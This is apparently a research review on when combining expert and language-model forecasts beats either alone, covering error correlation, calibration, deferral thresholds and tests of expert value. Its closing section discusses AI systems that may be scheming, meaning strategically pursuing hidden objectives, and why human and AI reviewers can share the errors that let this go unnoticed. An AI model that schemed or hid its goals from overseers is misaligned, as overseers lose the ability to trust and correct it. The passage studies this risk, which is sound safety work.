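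Byun and Wilder attribute these small gains to the human forecasts being much more accurate than GPT-5-mini's, with squared errors of 0.0052 and 0.0285 respectively. But only the human figure reflects rescaling. Without it, the human error is 0.0104. Rescaling could also greatly reduce the model's error, since GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones in similar experiments. So it is unclear whether people forecast better than GPT-5-mini here, or whether combining human and model forecasts would beat a rescaled model.

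Byun and Wilder also tested whether weights carry over between topics, by fitting them on all the survey topics but one and then forecasting the effects in the topic left out. For attitudes to immigration, the squared error was 0.0029 with weights from other topics and 0.0005 with weights from the same topic. For race and ethnicity the figures were 0.0026 and 0.0004, but for agenda setting and gender norms the source of the weights made little difference. The 43 experiments were spread over ten topics, so some topics had only a few. Effects from one experiment may also have appeared in both the fitting and the testing data, which would make weights from the same topic look more accurate than they are. Even so, the error correlation in one set of experiments seems to be a poor predictor of the correlation in another.

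### Weaker models that improve a better forecast

A later study, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026), avoids the problem of chance in the outcome. It separates two questions that a model's accuracy score combines. Replacement advantage is whether the model is more accurate than an existing forecast. Combination value is how much the existing forecast would improve if it moved partway towards the model's forecast, or away from it.

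To measure combination value, they take the model's disagreement with the existing forecast and multiply it by the existing forecast's error, then average over many questions. If the existing forecast tends to be too high when the model's is lower, and too low when the model's is higher, the average is negative and the model deserves a positive weight. A model with no advance knowledge of how chance will fall disagrees upwards as often before lucky outcomes as before unlucky ones, so chance averages out. The greatest possible reduction in squared error is

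(average of disagreement × error)² / (average of disagreement²).

For the two replication forecasters this is 0.01² / 0.02 = 0.005, exactly the gain from their plain average.

Tiwari and colleagues applied this approach to 4,974 yes-or-no questions about world events. The existing forecasts came from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models. The language models were two versions each of gpt-oss and Llama 3, which were given only the question, its date and the rules for settling it. The method learned separate weights for each source of forecasts, using earlier questions that had been settled. If a source had few settled questions, its weights stayed close to the overall weights.

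The best language model's squared error was 25 percent higher than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the two reduced the existing forecasts' error by 3.35 percent (plausible range 1.8 to 4.9). This is complementarity in the strict sense, although here the language model was the weaker member, which is unusual, and a forecaster who compared only accuracy would have discarded it.

The gain depended on how much information the existing forecasts contained. It was about 7 percent on INFER, a forecasting platform, and 5 percent on the prediction market Manifold, but less than 1 percent on Polymarket, where it could have been zero. Across markets and crowds, the total weight on the language models fell from 0.20 for the quarter of questions with the least participation to 0.03 for the quarter with the most. Forecasts from larger crowds may already include most of the information a model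 could add, though questions that attract many forecasters may also differ in other ways.

In another comparison, Tiwari and colleagues showed the language models the existing forecast before asking for their own. The models became more accurate, but their combination value fell by more than half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072, and the correlation between their forecasts and the existing ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84. A model that sees an expert's answer first can therefore become more accurate but less useful to that expert, because part of the improvement comes from the expert's own answer.

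On 1,173 later questions that Tiwari and colleagues had set aside, the gain was almost as large but no longer statistically significant. The language models were also far from the strongest available and could not search for news. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) examined stronger models across 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The models added almost no information to the price in a busy market, and larger models added no more than smaller ones. Superforecasters added about ten times as much or more, though only one round had human forecasts. The paper is a preprint from a little-known group, but its findings agree with the result for Polymarket.

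None of these questions were about the results of experiments, and few scientific forecasts can start from a heavily traded market. More often the existing forecast is the opinion of one expert or a small panel. That situation is closer to the one for thinly traded questions, where the language models helped most.

### Whether newer models make more similar mistakes

If models increasingly make the same mistakes, a second model becomes a worse substitute for an expert. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. It considered only the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Counting agreement on all questions would have made any two accurate models look similar, because both are usually right.

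| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often on wrong answers. But accurate models also agreed more than inaccurate ones, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for how often two accurate models would agree by chance. Harder questions made models only slightly more alike, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend.

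These questions have fixed answers, so chance in the outcome cannot inflate the figures, but mistakes in the answer key could. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will appear to share an error, and such cases make up a growing share of the recorded "errors" as models improve. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, for people as well as models. The measure is useless on a test like BrainBench, where each question has only one wrong answer.

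*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models amount to a single oracle with some noise. But the errors are again forecast minus outcome, so part of the correlation comes from chance in the outcomes, which affects every model's error. The site's human crowd had a squared error of 0.084 on the same questions, about half that of the models. If all of the crowd's error was unavoidable, removing that amount from the models' errors would still leave a correlation of about 0.5. If the crowd could have done better, the remaining correlation would be higher. The models seem to share many avoidable errors, though probably fewer than the 0.77 correlation suggests.

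In Spiro's data, the crowd before ChatGPT's release overestimated and underestimated the likelihood of events in much the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five areas. On technology questions, both overestimated the likelihood by about 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that models learned these biases from human writing. On questions settled after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28, but it came from only 60 questions, and with only five areas, either correlation could be due to chance.

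People and models can also share errors because one copied the other. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that human forecasts may be in a model's training data or search results, where the model could copy them. People could also copy models, but Spiro found no clear sign of this on Metaculus. Across 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the crowd moved towards the models' forecasts no more than its general movement towards the truth would explain. The test could easily have missed a small effect.

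*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) proposes giving each AI forecaster some evidence the others lack. Forecasters with identical evidence tend to make the same mistakes, and discussion among them can only reinforce a shared view. In the paper's mathematical model, private evidence reduces the group's error as long as the forecasters' errors in reading it are not perfectly correlated. A scientist's unpublished knowledge of a field is private evidence of this kind.

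Such evidence has to become more distinctive as models improve. For the expert in the earlier example, whose errors had 1.5 times the spread of the model's, the limit on the error correlation was 0.67. If the next model's errors have half the spread and the expert does not improve, the limit drops to 0.33. Studies of growing similarity have compared models with one another. None followed the same experts' forecasts across several generations of models to test whether the correlation between expert and model errors stays below the falling limit.

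## Model confidence on single cases and how people use it

Even if an expert and a model make different mistakes, someone has to decide which to believe in each case. The model's confidence can help only if it tends to be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong, which good calibration does not guarantee.

### A calibrated model with useless confidence

Suppose two models each make 100 yes-or-no predictions and get 70 right. The first reports 70 percent confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user identify the 30 wrong predictions. The second reports 99 percent confidence on half the cases, where it gets 45 of 50 right, and 80 percent on the other half, where it gets 25 of 50 right. It is overconfident on both halves, but a user can tell from its confidence which half is more likely to contain errors.

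An expert who is right 60 percent of the time on both halves could take over the second model's less confident half. The model would then get 45 cases right and the expert 30, for a total of 75, which is more than either would get alone. With the first model, the expert could only take over cases at random, which would lower the expected score.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 70 |
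| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.20 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.219 |
| Right answers with the expert's help | 70 or fewer | 75 |

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of calibration. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get a perfect score of zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence.

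Applied to confidence, the AUC is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. It measures discrimination, which *CALIBER* (2026) calls failure prediction and which is separate from calibration. The Brier score mixes the two properties, and in this example it slightly favours the model whose confidence is useless.

Poor calibration is also much easier to repair. A user who has seen enough of the second model's results can read "99 percent" as 90 and "80 percent" as 50. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes such a correction for the confidence that four language models stated in words. It cut their calibration error from 0.16–0.27 to 0.03 or less. The AUC of the stated confidence was only 0.53 to 0.60, and the correction could not improve it, because relabelling leaves the order of the cases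 unchanged. The same distinction applies to numerical forecasts. GPT-4 predicted social science effects about twice as large as the real ones but still ranked them well.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gives an extreme example from mathematics. A model estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 62 percent, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model resolved only 9. The AUC was still 0.71. The model resolved 6 of the 26 conjectures to which it had given at least a 70 percent chance, and 3 of the other 61. A mathematician with the budget for 26 attempts could therefore have used the estimates to choose which conjectures to try, despite their poor calibration. However, nine successes are too few to measure the advantage precisely.

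### Deferral by threshold

The simplest way to use confidence is to accept the model's answer when its confidence is above some threshold and to ask the expert otherwise. If c is the share of cases on which the user accepts the model's answer, then

overall accuracy = c × (model's accuracy on those cases) + (1 − c) × (expert's accuracy on the rest).

Handing a model's low-confidence cases to an expert beats using the model alone exactly when the expert is more accurate than the model on those cases, and beats using the expert alone exactly when the model is more accurate on the cases it keeps. The best threshold for handing over a case is usually the confidence level at which the model and the expert are equally likely to be right.

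Researchers often plot the model's accuracy on the accepted cases against c. For the second model above, the curve is at 90 percent when the user accepts half of the answers and falls to 70 percent when the user accepts them all. The first model's curve is flat at 70 percent.

The curve does not measure the accuracy of the expert, who may struggle with the same cases as the model. If the expert in the example were right on 70 percent of the model's confident half and 50 percent of the other half, the expert's average would still be 60 percent, but deferral would score 45 + 25 = 70 percent, no better than the model alone.

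In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) drew these curves for judgments of research ideas. They turned recent articles from eight fields into short pitches without the methods, results or authors' names. The task was to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each article, so guessing would score 25 percent. Small models fine-tuned on earlier articles averaged about 61 percent. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, they averaged 94.6 percent, ranging from 82 percent in political science to 100 percent in psychology. That is only 12 to 20 pitches per field, but accuracy was higher on them in all eight fields.

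Gong and colleagues suggest accepting the most confident predictions and sending the uncertain ones to human reviewers. Their results for management, the only field where they also tested people, give reason to doubt that this would help. The majority vote of 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right on 41.6 percent of the pitches that had a clear winner, while the best model was right on 59.2 percent of all the pitches. Even if that model had been right on every pitch in its most confident tenth, it would have been right on about 55 percent of the rest, so sending all of those to the experts would probably have lowered accuracy.

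Handing pitches to the experts would make sense only where the model is right less than about 42 percent of the time, and only if the experts do no worse on those pitches than on the others. The experts' confidence did not help in choosing, because it was not noticeably higher when they were right. A journal's tier is also an imperfect measure of an idea's quality.

### How much current models' confidence reveals

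The evidence is mixed on whether models' confidence tracks their accuracy when they predict research results. Luo and colleagues found that the perplexity gap was a useful guide to accuracy on BrainBench. In SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Accuracy stayed near 20 percent at every level, so using a confidence threshold to select predictions would not have helped. Background information compiled by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points but hardly changed their stated confidence.

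One possible reason for the difference is that BrainBench derived confidence from the probabilities a model assigned to the text, while SciPredict asked models to state it in words. But the two tests also differ in their models, subjects and question formats, so comparing them can't show whether this is the reason. A fairer comparison uses both kinds of confidence on the same questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, confidence derived from probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.75, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for confidence stated in words. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also found that probabilities separated them better.

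These tests used questions with known answers, and the advantage may not hold more generally. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about which kind is better, and shows that the result can depend on how researchers measure the two, even when the answers are identical.

Probabilities can also be misleading. On the research pitches, GPT-5.5's probabilities had a calibration error of 0.63. It was right 32 percent of the time, so if it was overconfident throughout, its confidence averaged about 95 percent. The best-calibrated of Gong and colleagues' fine-tuned models had an error of 0.09 on the same task. Both errors were calculated from probabilities, so the difference is probably due to training on past outcomes.

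Training on outcomes has improved calibration for future events too. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model on about 2,100 forecasting questions, which reduced its calibration error on new questions from 0.185 to 0.128. That was lower than the error of any frontier model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5. The improvement doesn't show that the model became better at distinguishing its right forecasts from its wrong ones, which deferral requires.

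Longer reasoning does not seem to make confidence more reliable. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that frontier models are overconfident on prediction-market questions and that reasoning versions have larger calibration errors. It attributes this to deliberation that raises confidence without adding evidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports a similar result on a task where models had to reproduce the confidence that human experts had assigned to statements about climate and cancer risks, which measures agreement with experts rather than accuracy. On the research pitches, extended reasoning did not improve accuracy. GPT-5.5 was right 31.2 percent of the time with it and 32.3 percent without it.

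Confidence can become less reliable on unfamiliar material. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and in African languages. In English, stated confidence and probabilities were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages, the calibration error was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for probabilities. The result suggests that a confidence threshold chosen on familiar questions could let through many wrong answers on unfamiliar ones, although an unfamiliar language isn't the same as an unfamiliar research topic.

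A threshold may also stop working when the model changes. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models questions from the prediction market Polymarket without any other information. On 34 questions about geopolitics, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 (lower is better), while the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.229. Across all topics, they scored 0.183 and 0.192, respectively. The geopolitics sample is small, but the other models also differed in which topics they forecast best. People who have learned which topics one version forecasts reliably may have to check again when they switch to the next.

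### Students with a GPT-4 chatbot

So far, the expert and the model have judged separately, but in practice people often see the model's answer before making up their minds. Lippert and colleagues tested this in a second study at the University of Auckland in 2023. The 223 participants, mostly students, forecast the same 24 effects about reactions to anger at work that experts and GPT-4 had forecast in the first study.

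All participants first had 25 minutes to make forecasts without help. Then 116 of them had another 25 minutes to revise their forecasts with a GPT-4 chatbot, while the other 107 could search the internet but not use a chatbot.

| | Median squared error before | Median squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| With the GPT-4 chatbot | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| With internet search | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The improvement was statistically significant with the chatbot but not with internet search. But the two improvements did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.11), so part of the chatbot group's gain may have come from having a second try.

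GPT-4 alone did far better than the people it was helping, and its typical response had a squared error of 0.09. If a participant with an error of 0.27 had averaged each forecast with GPT-4's, their error would have fallen to 0.17 or lower, however similar the participant's mistakes were to GPT-4's. If the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, it would have fallen to about 0.09. Moving only about 8 to 18 percent of the way towards GPT-4's forecasts would have reduced a participant's error from 0.27 to 0.23.

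Some participants may have seen worse forecasts than those, because they could ask the chatbot whatever they liked, whereas Lippert and colleagues had asked GPT-4 for all 24 numbers in a single prompt. Still, most participants got little of the large gain available to them.

The students also knew more than their individual errors suggest. Before that group used the chatbot, the average of its forecasts had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured effects, slightly higher than GPT-4's or the experts' in the first study. But the students' average had a squared error of 0.13, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4's, so they ranked the effects well but estimated their size poorly. A formula that rescaled the students' average and combined it with GPT-4's might have beaten both. The internet group's average had a correlation of only 0.84, though, so the 0.92 may be partly luck.

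### A deliberately bad assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, tested how bad advice from a model affects people's forecasts. They had 991 online participants forecast six quantities for the end of December 2023, such as the number of commercial flights in operation and the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

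When asked for its own forecasts, the bad assistant was further off than the good one on all six questions. Its forecast for the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea was almost six times the actual figure, while the good assistant's was about 20 percent too high. Yet participants' errors were 28 percent smaller with the bad assistant than in the control group, and 24 percent smaller with the good one.

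The bad assistant did so well largely because of a single question, about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power on its network. Many participants seem to have given something closer to Bitcoin's price, a far smaller number. Those with the bad assistant gave much higher answers, which happened to be nearer the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41 percent and the bad one by 29 percent. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question after seeing the data, but their reason is plausible.

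Even then, people did better with the bad assistant than with the control model, so they clearly didn't just copy its forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may itself improve people's thinking.

With the Bitcoin question left out, the median forecast had an average error of 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the bad one. The bad assistant therefore made individuals more accurate on average but made the group's median much less accurate. This can happen if advice prevents people's largest errors but pushes everyone in the same direction. A few extreme forecasts have little effect on a median, so preventing them doesn't offset an error that most of the group shares.

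The study did not compare participants against an assistant working alone, so it doesn't test complementarity. It doesn't strictly show a gain over unaided people either, because the control group also had a chatbot, which could have distracted or misled them.

### What happens when people see the model's confidence

In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the losses from combining humans and AI came mostly from people using advice in this way. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to how well the combinations did. A threshold rule uses the confidence every time, whereas a person may ignore it or not know how much weight to give it.

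The kind of task mattered. Human-AI combinations scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better of the human and the AI when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 above it when they had to create something, though this gain was not statistically significant. Predicting whether a finding will replicate is much closer to choosing than to creating.

Threshold deferral assigns each case to the model or to the expert, so it involves no advice. Only three of the more than 100 experiments in the meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average gain over the better of the two working alone was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance. In their later analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better when people and AI divided the work. That comparison is exploratory, and the studies that divided the work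 may have differed in other ways.

### Mistaking agreement for new evidence

People can also misjudge how much a model's answer adds to what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northwestern University, analyses correlation neglect, the mistake of treating an AI's advice as independent evidence when the person and the AI have drawn on some of the same information.

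Suppose a scientist and an AI each estimate an effect from four equally reliable clues, such as the results of earlier experiments. Both also start from the same general expectation about how large such effects tend to be, which is worth as much as four clues. If the scientist treats all of the AI's clues as new, the expected squared error of the final estimate is

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = g + h + a.

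Here g, h and a are the amounts of information in the general expectation, the scientist's clues and the AI's clues, all equal to 4. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the scientist already has. The first term is the error without overlap, and the second is the error that overlap adds.

The scientist's squared error alone is 1/(g + h) = 0.125. The AI's is the same, so anything below 0.125 is complementarity.

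| Clues in common | Error with the best use of the advice | Error if the scientist ignores the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 33% lower | 33% lower |
| 2 of 4 | 14% lower | 11% lower |
| 3 of 4 | 7% lower | no change |
| 4 of 4 | no change | 11% higher |

With three clues in common, the advice contains enough new information to reduce the error by 7 percent, but counting the shared clues twice cancels that gain. With all four in common, the advice adds no new information and makes the scientist's prediction worse, because the scientist mistakes the repeated evidence for confirmation and moves too far from the general expectation. In every row, the scientist would believe that the error had fallen by a third.

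The paper is theoretical, but it cites earlier experiments in which people neglected correlation. It also cites a study of radiologists whose diagnoses got worse with AI predictions in some situations. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, a researcher also reports finding that people fail to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's.

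In science the overlap could be large, since experts and language models learn from much of the same literature. According to the paper's model, making the AI more capable would not reduce the overlap if it still drew on the same pool of information, because it would pick up clues familiar and unfamiliar to people in the same proportion as before. Overlap would fall if the AI gained access to other kinds of data. It would also fall if developers trained the AI to predict what people miss, which the researchers recommend.

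Life Science Network's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a copy of MIT's November 2026 announcement, describes another remedy. When a radiologist is likely to take the AI's agreement as confirming a wrong diagnosis, the interface could show the AI's uncertainty and suggest looking for other evidence.

### Why a formula can keep a gain that people lose

A regression fitted to past cases doesn't count shared evidence twice. If the model mostly repeats what the expert's forecast already contains, the two forecasts rise and fall together, and the fitted weights account for this. It also applies the same weights to every case, while the Auckland students each had to decide how far to move towards GPT-4 without knowing how accurate they or GPT-4 were.

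To use a formula, researchers need the judgment the expert made before seeing the model's. The language models that Tiwari and colleagues tested became more accurate after seeing an existing forecast, but less useful for improving it. The same may well be true of an expert who has read the model's answer. Lippert and colleagues collected each participant's forecasts before providing the chatbot, so researchers can compare a formula with what people did on their own.

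People might learn to use AI advice better if they were told how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most studies overlooked ways of helping people learn, such as telling them the outcomes. Humans and AI performed somewhat better together in studies that gave this feedback. AI explanations were associated with better performance than either the human or the AI achieved alone when people also received feedback, and with worse performance than the better of the two when they did not. These results only compare different studies, and the paper calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

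Feedback is slow in research because an experiment can take months or years, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one that gave the advice. A formula needs outcomes too, but researchers can fit it to many experts' forecasts at once, while each expert sees only a few results.

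## Whether complementarity or superiority should decide when to defer

Suppose a laboratory has a model that predicts better than its experts do. Under a superiority criterion, it would defer to the model. Under a complementarity criterion, it would keep consulting the experts as long as their judgment improved the result. It could also set aside the average performance of both and ask who is better on each kind of case.

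### The case for each criterion

The argument for superiority starts with evidence that people often make results worse when they can overrule a better model. The radiologists who read knee scans were wrong in most of their overrides, and in the 2024 meta-analysis, adding people to a more accurate AI lowered accuracy on average. Speed is another reason to defer. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, suggests in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. Research that waited for human approval at every step would lose most of that speed. Even supporters of complementarity accept part of this argument. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind write in *Human-AI Complementarity* that if AI alone keeps outperforming teams of humans and AI, there is little reason to keep humans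 in most decisions.

The argument for complementarity is that average accuracy does not show whether the expert knows something the model lacks. An algorithm that predicts a patient's outcome usually has only the structured data in the health record, while a doctor can also draw on training and intuition. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) concludes that the question is often whether human judgment can improve the best feasible algorithm, regardless of which is more accurate on average. But if experts add nothing to the available data, *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) suggests that an organisation might automate the task or limit how far people can override the algorithm.

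Jain and colleagues' experiment illustrates deferring case by case. They built an AI that searched the web and judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, and the majority vote of paid online raters was right on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the raters were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

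That is complementarity in the strict sense, and it could not have been predicted from either average. But the gain may be smaller on new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62 percent threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it. Their reference answers also came from human raters, which could favour people if careful and ordinary raters tend to make the same mistakes.

The gain also took roughly two hours of human time per extra right answer. The raters' verdicts were right on about 30 more of those 280 sentences than the AI's, and the raters gave 5.5 ratings per sentence at about 25 ratings an hour.

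### Putting a price on the expert's time

In the table of 100 judgments, the model was right on 80 questions and the expert on 65. A rule that overrode the model 12 times, correctly in 8 cases, got 84 right. But the expert has to judge all 100 questions to find the disagreements. Suppose instead that the model's confidence is used to pick 30 questions, on which the expert gets 18 right and the model 14. Deferring to the expert on only those 30 also gives 84 right answers.

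If each expert judgment costs $50, the total cost depends on how expensive a wrong answer is.

| Policy | Right answers | Expert judgments | Total cost if an error costs $1,000 | Total cost if an error costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 65 | 100 | $40,000 | $75,000 |
| Model alone | 80 | 0 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Expert judges everything, 12 overrides | 84 | 100 | $21,000 | $37,000 |
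| Expert judges 30 questions | 84 | 30 | $17,500 | $33,500 |

Superiority settles whose answer should be the default. The model is both cheaper and more accurate than the expert, so its answer should stand unless there is a specific reason to override it. This does not settle whether to pay for the expert's judgment as well. That depends on whether

net corrections × cost of an error > expert judgments × cost of a judgment.

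Net corrections are the errors that the expert's overrides fix minus the errors they introduce. Even a free expert isn't worth consulting for accuracy unless there are net corrections, and an expert who makes them may still be too expensive. When an error costs $1,000, having the expert judge every case achieves complementarity but costs $1,000 more than using the model alone.

The first two criteria therefore apply to different decisions, and a laboratory can consistently accept both. It can use the model's answer by default because the model is better, and still keep the expert because the expert's corrections are worth the expert's time.

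Deferring case by case means testing for complementarity and superiority separately in each kind of case. This can save a lot of money because the expert sees only the cases where they are likely to help. It is hard to define the kinds of case before seeing the results, but defining them afterward is unreliable, because 100 questions can be divided in so many ways that the expert will beat the model by luck in some of the groups.

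### Testing whether experts add information

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a way to choose the groups that doesn't depend on where the expert happened to do well. They start from a simple idea. If a doctor can tell which of two patients with identical X-rays is ill, the doctor must know something that the X-ray does not show. Identical X-rays hardly ever occur, so Alur and colleagues look for cases that a chosen class of models cannot usefully tell apart. A group S qualifies if, for every model f in the class,

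|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α.

Here X is the information the model receives, Y is the outcome and α is a small tolerance. Within such a group, no model's predictions rise and fall noticeably with the outcome, and the test is whether the expert's judgments do.

If the expert's judgments are correlated with the outcome within the group, the expert can improve on every model in the class. Fitting a line that predicts the outcome, Y, from the expert's judgment, E, reduces the squared error within the group by Cov(Y, E)² / Var(E). A judgment between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most one quarter, so the reduction is at least 4 × Cov(Y, E)². Alur and colleagues prove that the fitted line beats any model in the class by at least 4 × Cov(Y, E)², minus an allowance of 2α. If the expert's judgments are uncorrelated with the outcome, the line is flat and gives the expert no weight.

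They applied the test to three radiologists and eight leading algorithms from a public competition, using 500 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority vote of five other radiologists served as the right answer. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But on 148 of the X-rays, all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung, so their answers could not separate the ill patients in this group from the healthy ones, whereas the radiologists' answers could to some extent.

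Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on this group. They measured performance by the correlation between answers and outcomes, and set it at zero for a judge who always gives the same answer, no matter how often that answer is right. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not, so we can calculate what would happen if a radiologist's "no" overrode the algorithms.

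| | Overrides right | Overrides wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms alone | – | – | 71.6% |
| First radiologist | 18 | 17 | 72.3% |
| Second radiologist | 20 | 29 | 65.5% |
| Third radiologist | 8 | 7 | 72.3% |

Two of the radiologists would have gained one correct diagnosis, and the other would have lost nine. So an expert can have information that the models lack and still not improve yes-or-no decisions. The information is more useful for estimating a probability. A patient in this group has a 72 percent chance of a collapsed lung, which rises to 79 percent if the first radiologist says yes and falls to 49 percent if that radiologist says no. A hospital could use that difference to decide who needs another scan. The difference would also matter more if a missed illness were much more or much less harmful than a false alarm.

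In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and predicted which groups had succeeded. A model that used 33 features of each photograph was right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for the best set of human judges. But among photographs for which the model made similar predictions, the human judgments still correlated with the results.

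The test needs cases with known outcomes and expert judgments. It assumes that new cases resemble the old ones and that predictions do not change outcomes. A funder that only runs the experiments it expects to succeed breaks the last assumption, because nobody learns how the others would have turned out. The test also needs enough cases in each group. Splitting the 103 replications in the pooled prediction markets into five groups would leave about 20 findings in each, and the correlation between expert forecasts and outcomes within a group would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant.

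The result also depends on the class of models, because experts might add a lot to eight particular algorithms and nothing to a better one.

### When nobody can check the answers

Such a test is impossible for many judgments about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the difficulty. Alignment researchers want to know whether a new system is scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They cannot safely find out by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it shows about the new system.

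Bowkis and colleagues call such judgments hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes in these judgments, but alignment researchers may discover them only after a developer has released a dangerous system.

Without the right answers, nobody can fill in the table of 100 judgments. An observer would see only that the expert and the model agreed on 65 questions and disagreed on 35. Those counts are consistent with the expert being right on 80 and the model on 65, but also with most of their shared answers being wrong. Agreement alone therefore can't establish superiority or complementarity. Byun and Wilder's condition for a safe gain doesn't help either, because it requires a minimum for how closely the model's forecasts track the truth.

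Agreement between the expert and the model is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the expert and the model are each right 80 percent of the time. If one of them calls the system safe, there is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous. If the other agrees, that chance falls to 6 percent when their errors are unrelated, but only to 14 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Nobody can measure that correlation on questions whose answers are unknown.

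Humans and AI models are likely to share some errors, because developers train models partly on human approval. This rewards a convincing mistake as much as a correct answer, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that human reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AIs doing research to make some mistakes that people would not. For example, an AI might reveal an experiment's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Such differences help less when a human reviews the model's work than when the two judge separately, because unfamiliar mistakes are harder to notice.

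Shi and colleagues found some evidence that AI help makes people's errors more like the model's. Without help, committees of raters were right on 36.7 percent of the questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong. This fell to 20.6 percent when raters saw three candidate answers from the model with reasons. The drop was similar when Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in most of the answers. The raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better where the model was right. These were not randomised comparisons, and the raters were not alignment researchers. But the human judgments were least useful on the questions where the model needed correcting, and this would not be visible from overall accuracy alone.

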